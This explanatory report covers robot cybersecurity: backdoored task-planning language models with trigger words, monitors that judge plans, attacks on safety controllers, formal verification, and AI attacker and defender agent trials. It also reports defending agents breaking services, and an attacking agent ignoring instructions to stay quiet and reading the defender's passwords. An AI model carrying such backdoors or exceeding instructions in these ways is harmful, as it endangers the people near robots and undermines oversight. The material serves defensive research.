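If the clean copy is read-only, the maker cannot remotely repair a flaw in it. Allowing updates would solve that problem, but an intruder who breaks the update process might then be able to change the copy too.

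### What nine agencies advise about AI and safety

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run factories, power plants and similar equipment. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), supports keeping AI away from the last line of protection. It says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

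The agencies see a role for AI in defence. They sort industrial systems into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5, and list "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" among the examples for those top two levels. They say language models are also typically used at those levels, while smaller predictive models can run closer to the machines. A local controller might use a predictive model to detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and providing a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

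The advice is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, not makers of household robots. It also fits a factory better than a single robot, where the "business network" and the motors may be a few centimetres apart. An agent that blocks a suspicious connection for security can also make a walking robot unsafe if the robot needs that connection to keep its balance.

### Harmful plans made of permitted movements

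Speed and force limits restrict a robot's movements regardless of their purpose. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025), a Binghamton University paper accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, shows why this matters. It hid malicious behaviour in the language models that plan a robot's tasks, and the robot worked normally until a secret trigger word appeared in its instructions.

Many robots send their instructions to a large shared model on a server, together with a small set of learned values that adapts it to a particular job. One attack corrupts only this small set and leaves the shared model alone. The attacker must supply the training data or have access to the training. The attack includes a method for choosing trigger words that the model does not confuse with ordinary ones. With 20 triggers, the least effective worked 98.1% of the time, and other words set off the attack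 in 1.6% of cases.

The attack succeeded in at least 97.3% of cases across seven fairly small models with two triggers each. Without a trigger, the models avoided harmful plans at least 99.4% of the time. In a household simulator, they also succeeded at normal tasks slightly more often on average than before the attack, so an owner would have little reason to suspect anything. The team then asked a real robot arm to serve an apple, with a trigger word added to the request. The arm picked up a toy knife and made a cutting movement at a toy hand. A robot arm could make this movement while staying well below an ordinary speed limit.

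*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such plans. The checker discards objects that play no part in the plan, then uses a language model to judge each action in turn, keeping a record of what has changed. The record matters because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup and, many actions later, serve coffee in it.

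To test it, the team inserted 91 harmful behaviours into household plans. They also tried a simpler method, in which the model reads the whole plan at once. For the three models that did best at this, the step-by-step checker made matters worse:

| Model | Share of alarms that were correct, whole plan | Share of alarms that were correct, step by step | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step |
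|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

These models raised alarms about innocent actions, such as walking towards a bin. Three weaker models caught between 51% and 79% of harmful plans when they read the whole plan, and did considerably better with the step-by-step method. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all six and may do better. But attacks are rare in real homes, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false.

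The checker also assumes the judging model is trustworthy, although the team's earlier attack corrupted a model of the same general kind. It is useful as an extra layer but is not the simple, trusted monitor that Simplex requires. A designer can write firm rules for a few cases, such as never closing the gripper on a knife, but Altaweel and colleagues note that such rules take expert work and rarely carry over to new settings.

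### Attacks on the safety system itself

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers that were supposed to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency. Their malware, Triton, could reprogram these controllers. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US Department of Justice alleges that Triton was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal.

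The safety system was meant to be separate, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) found that the owner had not properly isolated its network. The intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety network. Some controllers accepted new programs only after somebody turned a physical key, but Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that others had been left in programming mode.

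Nobody was hurt, partly through luck. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant went into a safe state. A more carefully tested program might have gone undetected, and AI agents make such testing easier. The shutdown also worked because a refinery, unlike a walking humanoid, can stop safely.

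Triton is strong evidence that attackers can reach a programmable safety controller even when it is a separate box, but it is weaker evidence against physical limits in general. Jeffries and colleagues recommend relay logic, which carries less risk of cyberattack, and physical barriers such as pressure-relief valves. The FBI advises owners to isolate the safety network, send its data out only through a one-way gateway, and sound an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. A robot maker could apply the same rules by giving the safety controller no wireless connection and requiring a technician to open the case to change it. Repairing a flaw in that controller would then require visiting every robot, so its software should be small and, ideally, proved correct.

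An intruder can also feed the safety controller false readings without altering the controller itself. If the monitor in the braking example receives a reading of three metres when the wall is one metre away, it will brake too late. In the helicopter test, false readings caused no crash because the researchers changed them inside the main computer, and the safety controller read the real sensors after each restart. Abdi and colleagues state that their guarantee fails if someone jams the sensors. A monitor with its own sensors, wired directly to it, is protected from readings falsified in the main computer. It also needs a different kind of measurement, such as a bumper that cuts the motor's power on contact, to protect against jamming or a misleading object in front of the camera.

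### Harm that stays within the limits

Physical limits don't prevent spying or data theft, which for many household robots are more likely than physical harm. A robot can send out sound, images or maps of a home while standing still. Restarts may interrupt an intruder who is copying data, but a few seconds can be enough to steal a password.

Force is the harder problem for robots that do useful work at home. Lifting a five-kilogram pan takes about 50 newtons, and helping a person out of a chair takes several times as much. A force limit high enough for these tasks also lets the robot push someone down the stairs. A robot can seriously wound someone with a knife using far less force, and can scald someone by tipping over a kettle with hardly any.

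Designers can make the limit depend on the situation, for example by allowing high force only while the robot moves slowly and a person holds down a switch. They can also build a gripper that cannot hold a kitchen knife, or leave the handling of hot liquids to people. Each choice removes a way to injure someone but also makes the robot less useful. A lawnmower that stops its blades whenever someone lifts it loses almost no usefulness, but a general household robot limited strictly enough to make every injury impossible could do very little.

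## The case for robot software proved free of whole classes of flaw

Limits on force and speed are designed for cases where an intruder controls the robot's software. Advocates of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement, want to leave intruders fewer ways in. If offensive agents eventually find every flaw in a program, fixing nine out of ten only gains time, but removing a whole class of flaw closes that route to every attacker. Galois, a research company that works on such proofs, hopes in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that they could replace "racing to patch the next vulnerability".

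Software proved free of whole classes of flaw should suit robots, which have long service lives and are rarely updated. A proof remains valid when attackers get a better AI model, as long as the program doesn't change and the assumptions behind the proof hold.

### What a proof covers

A proof about software needs a program, a mathematical model of how it runs, and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Take a speed limiter that receives a requested speed *v*, in metres per second, and passes on a speed *f*(*v*):

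*f*(*v*) = *v* if *v* ≤ 1, and 1 otherwise

Suppose the specification is that *f*(*v*) ≤ 1 for every *v*. The proof has two cases. If *v* is at most 1, the result is *v*, which meets the limit. Otherwise the result is exactly 1, which also meets it. These cases cover every possible request, while a tester could try only some of them.

The robot can still reverse at full speed, because *f*(−3) = −3, which is less than 1. The developer should have required −1 ≤ *f*(*v*) ≤ 1. Proof checking could not have revealed the mistake, since the program meets its specification.

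The formal model of a program can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a developer at Anthropic who had Claude translate a program into the language of a proof assistant and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not prove the program correct, because the proofs apply to the translation, which may differ from the original.

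### A small kernel that keeps programs apart

Nobody has proved all the software on a humanoid correct, so the usual plan is to prove a small part correct and use it to confine the rest. One such part is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system reduced to a few essential jobs, such as controlling memory and communication between programs. Each program holds permissions, called capabilities, and the kernel rejects any request they do not cover.

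The company that maintains many of the seL4 proofs reports their progress in its news for the year, Proofcraft (2026). The three main results are:

- **Correctness:** the kernel's code behaves as its specification describes.
- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data without permission.
- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn information without permission.

In August 2026 Proofcraft completed the third proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that many robots' computers use.

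Suppose a walking robot ran its Wi-Fi, camera and motor programs in separate compartments on seL4. An intruder who took over the Wi-Fi program would gain only that program's permissions. If the program could only send destinations to the planner, the intruder might send the robot to the wrong room but could not watch through the camera or set the force of a joint. On the Unitree G1, by contrast, commands hidden in the Wi-Fi settings ran with full administrator rights.

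The kernel enforces whatever division the developer chooses, even a bad one. If the developer lets the Wi-Fi program command the motors directly, an intruder who takes over that program can command them too. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as documented and that devices able to write straight into memory, such as some network cards, cannot bypass the kernel.

A robot also needs its programs to run on time. An intruder who keeps the processor busy could make a humanoid fall without touching the balance program's data. seL4 has a configuration that can limit how much processor time each program gets. It is meant for mixed-criticality systems, in which important and unimportant programs share a processor. Proofcraft proved this configuration correct on RISC-V processors in June 2026 and will adapt the proof to Arm. It is still extending the proofs to processors with several cores,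 which most advanced robots have.

### DARPA's test on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The main test on real vehicles was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2012. Some teams rebuilt the vehicles' software, and a separate "red team" of professional hackers attacked the results.

The developers rewrote a small quadcopter's flight software in a language that rules out common memory errors and added authentication to its radio link. The red team had the source code but found no way to take over the rebuilt quadcopter. Authentication is an ordinary security measure, so the quadcopter's resistance did not come from proofs alone.

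The second aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its developers kept existing Linux software but moved it into virtual machines (sealed-off simulated computers) running on seL4. They put more critical functions in separate compartments. In a 2015 test, the red team had six weeks and started with control of one compartment, more access than a real attacker could expect. They could not break out of it or disrupt the helicopter's flight.

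*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a helicopter flight in February 2017 during which hostile camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

HACMS is better evidence for isolation than anything yet published about consumer robots, because the attackers started inside the system and still failed. It also showed that engineers can add a proven kernel to an existing machine. But the attackers were people, and many copies of an offensive agent could try far more approaches than a human team could in six weeks. Isolation, like SROS2, cannot stop an intruder in the camera's compartment from sending false images.

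### The cost of proofs, and what changed in 2026

Such methods stayed rare mainly because they take so much work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the original seL4 proof at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, proving a million lines of robot software would take about 2,300 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

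astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes two obstacles besides cost: some older programming languages lack the mathematical definitions a proof needs, and developers may not adopt proven code even when it exists.

Language models suit this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it therefore does not matter if a model invents nonsense, and he expected proofs to become much cheaper as a result.

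Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote them in a project with a company called Theorem. The team started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude then proved that the same programs would not crash on any input up to a fixed size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact bounds, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists further exclusions:

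| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test entry points in 123 libraries | Code that these tests do not reach |
| Input | Any input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check | Whether the output is right, unless the test checks it |
| Computer | A model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed memory budget | Faulty hardware |
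| Type of program | One thread, with all library code built in | Several threads, or libraries loaded while the program runs |

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. That is too much for anyone to read, but the checker examines every line. People still need to read the specifications and the model of the computer.

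Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML, a common format for settings files. In one case Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the published standard. Claude could not prove some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

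A robot maker can't simply copy these results. Most robots' main computers use Arm or x86 processors, and their programs typically run several threads and load libraries at startup. A balance program also has to keep running for hours, whereas a fuzz test reads one input and stops. The proofs best suit code that reads data from outside the robot, such as an image, a map or an update file, which is where many attacks begin.

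The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof, written by AI models with expert guidance, about a complete Linux program on x86. The proof shows that the approach can work on x86, but it covers one program that loads no outside libraries, and the effort needed for larger software remains unclear.

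### Memory-safe languages and audits before sale

A memory-safe language such as Rust gives a narrower guarantee than a proof but takes much less work. In C and C++, the languages of ROS 2's core libraries, a mistake can let a program write past the end of a list or read memory it has already released, and attackers can use such errors to run their own code. The Rust compiler rejects most programs that could make these errors, and a running program stops if it tries to go past the end of a list. Developers don't have to write proofs, but they must rewrite existing code, and a program that stops abruptly can still make a robot fall.

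Rust also lets developers mark parts of a program "unsafe" and take responsibility for those parts themselves. Rust's standard library needs such code, and volunteers and companies have been trying to verify it. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports 725 hand-written checks in the first year, plus more than 50 proofs with a tool suited to complicated data structures, before manual work reached its limit.

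The other inexpensive option is to have an offensive agent attack a robot before it goes on sale. The makers of the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner could have run a search like CAI's in a working day, aided by their own source code and designs. Such an audit also finds missing passwords, which a compiler cannot detect.

Reports from such audits need checking. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent work out what popular Python packages should do and then test whether they did it. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% valid, although 86% of the reports a model had ranked highest were valid. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

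An audit also cannot show that no flaws remain. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for 21 known bugs, with three runs per method for each bug:

| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the broken rule |
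|---|---|---|
| Reading and testing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct, informally | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many paths through the code at once | 0 | 2 confirmed |

The last column overstates how well the models would do in practice, because the researchers told them which rule each bug broke, and a robot maker would not know that in advance. The difference still suggests that makers should write down rules such as "no motor command without a login" and give them to the auditing agent, even if they never attempt a full proof.

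Newer models found more bugs with the agent method. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, found one of the 21 bugs, and about a year later Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A robot that passed an audit with the first model could face attackers whose models find far more bugs. Makers would need to repeat the audit throughout the robot's life and be able to send out repairs, and much of a proof's appeal is that it avoids this work.

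### Missing passwords and shared keys

Most flaws that researchers have found in robots are not the kind of programming error that Rust or a no-crash proof rules out. The table rates two of the remedies against earlier cases. The ratings are judgements based on the published descriptions, not test results.

| Flaw | Memory-safe language or no-crash proof | Programs kept apart by a proven kernel |
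|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower's maintenance service without a password | No help | Little help, since the service controls the whole computer |
| One login for all lawnmowers of a make | No help | No help |
| Commands hidden in the G1's Wi-Fi settings | No help | Could confine the intruder to the set-up program |
| Memory error in the G1 EDU's Wi-Fi program | Prevents it | Could confine the intruder to the set-up program |
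| Shark certificates with too many permissions | No help | No help, since the flaw is in the cloud |

A proof can cover logins if somebody specifies them. The requirement might be:

*for every motor command the robot carries out, the owner logged in earlier and that login is still valid*

An attempt to prove that the exoskeleton obeyed only authorised users would have failed at once, because its Bluetooth link accepted commands from strangers. But a maker who thought to write that requirement would probably have added a login anyway. Proof is more useful when a robot accepts hundreds of commands and its maker has forgotten to protect one of them.

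The wording of the specification is critical here too. A maker could correctly prove that a lawnmower obeys only people who hold its secret login, even though every mower of that make has the same login. To rule out the G1 EDU attack, which used a genuine key, the specification would have to cover the robot, the app and the cloud together, and define who counts as the owner.

### Suppliers' firmware

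Robot makers buy radio chips, cameras and motor controllers that contain their suppliers' firmware. They often get only the compiled version, so they cannot prove anything about the source code. The proofs of 2026 weaken this objection somewhat, because Claude and Zellic worked on compiled programs. But some chips prevent anyone from reading their firmware, and others have unusual processors that nobody has modelled. An outsider may also not know what the firmware is supposed to do, and so could prove little more than that it doesn't crash.

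Open source code does not guarantee safe firmware either. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic found the flaw with an internal research model and helped repair it, but says the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

A designer can instead treat the firmware as hostile and isolate it, as HACMS did with the helicopter's camera software. This works well for a Wi-Fi chip that handles only encrypted messages, because the chip can block messages but cannot forge them. It does not work for a motor controller, whose firmware directly controls how hard a joint pushes. The controller needs either proven software from the supplier or a separate limiter.

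### When the checking tools are wrong

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but does not automatically trust systems described as formally verified, because they can still have bugs, including in the tools and supporting code. jmason (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a test of a program with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the tester found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need.

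In December 2026, Anthropic found flaws in two important checking tools. When the team asked Claude to prove that the Rust compiler upholds its guarantee about safe code, Claude found dozens of counterexamples, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026). One was a five-line program that uses no "unsafe" code but reads released memory through a flaw more than seven years old. A month earlier, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) had reported memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries.

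The second tool is the eBPF verifier, a safety check in the Linux kernel. Linux can run small add-on programs inside its kernel, for example to monitor network traffic, and the verifier must first reject any that could misuse memory. Claude found more than a hundred errors in the verifier, which could let unsafe programs through.

The two sets of flaws carry different risks. An intruder who sends data to a robot cannot choose what its developers wrote in Rust, so the compiler flaw matters only if they accidentally wrote code that triggers it or a hostile contributor added some. With eBPF, the attacker may write the program that the verifier checks. Someone with limited access to a robot could use a verifier bug to take over the kernel, although many Linux systems let only administrators load eBPF programs.

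Neither tool checks proofs like those for the 123 libraries. That project used the proof assistant Rocq, which has a small core that checks every step. The proofs are about the compiled program, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get a false proof past such a checker. However, no such checker covers the model of the processor and of Linux, and an error in that model could mean that a valid proof does not apply to the real machine.

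Hardware designs also contain errors. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in the same project Claude found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips, and that Caliptra's developers have since repaired it. A flaw in a shared compiler, kernel or chip design is a common-cause failure for every product that relies on it.

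## Whether defensive agents hold off AI attackers in tests

Proofs will cover only part of a robot's software for the foreseeable future, so some attackers will find a way in. Supporters of defensive agents expect an AI model to stop these attackers before they reach the motors. Its success depends largely on how fast each side works.

### A race between attacker and defender

Suppose an attacker has to complete three steps: join the robot's Wi-Fi network, take over its operating system and gain access to the motor commands. Each step takes 10 minutes on average, and the defence takes 60 minutes on average to detect the attacker and shut them out. Assume also that these times are exponential, which means that the chance of finishing in the next minute is always the same, however long the work has already taken. The attacker then completes any one step before the defence responds with probability:

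60 / (60 + 10) = 6/7

The attacker must do this three times, so the chance of success is (6/7)³, or 63%. In general, for *n* steps with a mean time of *s* each, and a mean response time of *T*:

*attacker's chance of success* = (*T* / (*T* + *s*))ⁿ

| Mean time per step | Mean time to detect and respond | Attacker's success, three steps | Attacker's success, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 63% | 40% |
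| 1 minute | 60 minutes | 95% | 91% |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 75% | 56% |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 12.5% | 1.6% |

An AI agent that needs only a minute per step wins 95% of the time against a defence that takes an hour to respond. Doubling the number of defensive layers barely lowers that rate, and cutting it to 12.5% would take 126 layers. A defence that responds in one minute needs only three layers to reach the same 12.5%.

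Real attacks are less regular than the calculation assumes. An attacker with a ready-made exploit may finish all three steps in seconds, and one who works quietly takes longer to detect. The calculation also ignores anything the defender does before the attack starts. A defender who has already closed the flaw doesn't need to act faster than the attacker, and the results of several of the tests below depended on whether the defender had done this.

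### Matches on identical machines

In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set AI agents against each other on Hack The Box, a commercial training site for hackers. Two teams each had a copy of the same vulnerable Linux machine and ran two agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One agent attacked the opposing team's machine and was given only its network address. The second defended its own team's machine and had the administrator password. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the site repeatedly checked whether the services on both machines still worked.

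The 23 matches, held in 2025, gave results for 46 teams:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in. But fewer than half of the teams that patched a flaw also kept everything running. The defending agents often broke a service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

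The paper finds "no significant difference" between the attackers' 28.3% and the 23.9% of defenders who kept full availability. In July 2026 Mayoral-Vilches cited this result as evidence of "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway". The sample is much too small to show that, because it cannot rule out a large advantage for attackers. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from a 13.6-point lead for defenders to a 22.3-point lead for attackers, or from a 3.6-point lead for defenders to a 29.7-point lead for attackers under the strictest definition of defence. Narrowing the first interval to five points either way would have required about 590 teams.

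Equal percentages would not mean the two sides were evenly matched, because breaking in and patching are different tasks. In the matches, the two were only loosely connected. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something, and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing. Some patches may have come too late or fixed the wrong flaw. Machines with obvious flaws may also have been easier both to patch and to attack.

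Many attacks probably failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. Twelve matches ended in a draw, usually because neither side captured anything, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People also had to step in when agents lost focus or could not get a tool to work. The matches are most useful for showing how much the results depend on the definition of success. The defenders' success rate fell from 54% to 15% as the requirements became more realistic.

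### Simulated networks with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in April 2026, moved the tests from single machines to simulated company and military networks. The attacker was an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the paper's summary, it succeeded 41 to 100% of the time without a defender and 0 to 55% of the time with one.

These ranges are not a fair comparison. The 41% is an average over eight networks, and only two of them had a defender. The second range leaves out the worst results in the paper's tables, where the attacker still reached between 60% and 85% of its targets on a defended network. The 55% figure seems to compare the six computers the attacker took over on one defended network with the eleven it had taken over without a defender.

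The most useful part of the study compares three places to put the defender. Each test lasted an hour, and the attacker tried to capture one target file on each computer:

| Defender | Captured on a network of 6 computers | Captured on a network of 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on a single important computer | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| A separate agent on every computer | 0 | 0 |
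| One central agent with access to all computers | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single computer made little difference. On the smaller network, the defender secured a web server within five minutes, so the attacker used a second server with the same flaw. The larger network had ten such servers, and the database that one agent guarded was not on the attacker's route. A robot whose agent watches only its Wi-Fi would have the same weakness, because an attacker could come in over Bluetooth.

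The study behind the perfect scores in the last two rows counted captured files but did not score availability. On the larger network, the defenders set every computer to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. A defender that switched off the whole network would have scored equally well. Under the rules of the 2025 matches, making the servers unreachable would have lost the defenders points. Blocking all messages between programs on a walking robot could make the robot fall.

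The researchers then used two more complex exercises from a company that trains military and government security teams. The defender now had a 30-minute head start as well as its network map and administrator passwords. The first exercise simulated a technology company's office network, where the attacker had previously taken just over four hours to take control of 11 of the 13 computers it found.

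With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, the attacker needed more than 12 hours and compromised six computers, but it still gained control of the system that manages all user accounts. The defender had changed the users' passwords but left the default logins on the network's monitoring tools. Those tools had recorded the defender's commands, including a new administrator password, which the attacker then read. A defensive agent on a robot could make the same mistake if it wrote new keys into a log that an intruder could open.

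Alias Robotics' smaller model, alias2-mini, did worse on this network. It detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, and removed malware that Opus had missed. But its 66 parallel agents didn't change any user passwords or the monitoring tools' logins. After four hours, one agent disabled password login on the defender's own computer without first installing a key, which permanently locked the defender out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender.

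The attacker had taken control of the account system more than two hours before the lockout, so the lockout did not cause the defeat. The run instead suggests that fast detection is not enough, because alias2-mini detected the attacker quickly but never completed an effective response.

The second exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, and the attacker took over none of the 15 computers. The attacker also took over none when alias2-mini was the defender, but strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place, kept the attacker out rather than the model. Alias2-mini put firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. This run is therefore better evidence for ordinary layers of security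 than for defensive agents.

The short length of the defended runs may also explain some of the success on this network. The researchers ended them after about seven and five hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. Without a defender, the attacker took over only three computers in its first four-hour session and needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over everything. The researchers also ran each combination of exercise and defending model only once, although they say that agents vary too much for single runs to be reliable.

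The attacker was unusually easy to detect because it made thousands of login attempts despite instructions to work quietly. The researchers caution that this probably made the defenders look better than they were. During development, the attacker also found the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, on a computer that both agents were using. The researchers then put the two agents on separate machines. This separation would not be possible on a robot with only one computer, because the defender would have to share it with any intruder.

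### The trial on two robots

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) reports the test most relevant to robots. An offensive agent attacked a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawnmower, first without protection and then with the current version of the Robot Immune System (RIS). On the humanoid, the attacker completed 79% of its objectives without RIS and 14% with it. On the mower, it completed 75% without RIS and 8% with it. The attacker never gained administrator rights on the protected humanoid or control of the protected mower's safety functions.

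If these figures hold up, RIS stops most of these attacks. They do not show that the defensive agent is responsible, because the trial switched it on together with RIS's firewall, safer settings and other ordinary layers. Some of the known flaws can be fixed without AI. For example, a firewall rule can block access to the mower's unprotected maintenance service. The paper also reports an inspection delay of less than 100 microseconds, which is far too short for a large language model to read and judge a message, so a conventional filter must handle at least some of the inspection.

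Mayoral-Vilches does not give the number of runs, the attacker's model or the test protocol. The number of objectives is also missing, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. A fall from 79% to 14% would fit 11 and then 2 out of 14 objectives, and a fall from 75% to 8% would fit 9 and then 1 out of 12. The results could therefore come from one attack on each robot in each condition, or from hundreds.

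The paper describes the defender's actions and response times as "illustrative", so they cannot show how quickly the agent reacted. Its account of availability is also inconsistent, since the text describes the machines as continuing to operate but the results table lists the mower as halted. Stopping may well be the right response for a mower, but it would not have counted as a full success in the 2025 matches.

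The paper also attributes all 38 flaws from the March 2026 tests to the mower, although only nine were in it. This error does not change the reported success rates, but it is a reason to see the underlying records before relying on those rates.

The trial also does not establish whether a generative agent can handle attacks nobody anticipated, which is the main argument for using one. Alias Robotics had already studied both robots, published their flaws and built both the attacking and the defending software. Its engineers could have prepared RIS for these attacks, as Soriano-Salvador and colleagues did when they wrote a rule for each attack in their tests of RIPS. A stronger trial would use flaws that the defender's developers had never seen.

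### Tests by other groups

The strongest independent evidence comes from CyberArena, a contest run by researchers from 2077AI, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that 12 combinations of models and agent software played 466 matches. Each agent attacked an opponent and protected its own services over three 20-minute rounds. Capturing the opponent's targets, protecting its own and keeping services working each counted for a third of an agent's score. The organisers checked that every service still did its job, so an agent could not win by shutting everything down.

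The organisers also gave three leading models the same problems with nobody defending the target. All three could solve 30 of the 40 problems. In the matches, their success on those 30 problems had fallen by the third round:

| Model | Success with no defender | Success in the third round against a defender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 35% |

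Defending agents can clearly make attacks harder while being scored on availability. The table probably overstates their effect somewhat, because each agent in a match had to split a fixed amount of time between attack and defence. Even so, attackers succeeded in a third to a half of cases, which would be far too often for a robot working next to people.

Speed mattered, much as the race calculation predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol installed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, while the other models' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol captured Claude Opus 4.8's target after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service half a minute later. Claude had found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it combined the three repairs and installed them only after 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost the target.

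Models that attacked well also tended to defend well, with a correlation of 0.85. This supports Mayoral-Vilches's view that the two tasks need similar skills. The correlation also suggests that a robot's small onboard model will usually lose to an attacker using one of the best models available. A defender can partly compensate for a weaker model by knowing its own system and starting early, although alias2-mini still lost on the office network with these advantages.

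*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of AI attackers on a well-protected simulated company network with no active defender. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

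Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The result is consistent with the earlier calculation for defence layers that block attempts but trigger no response.

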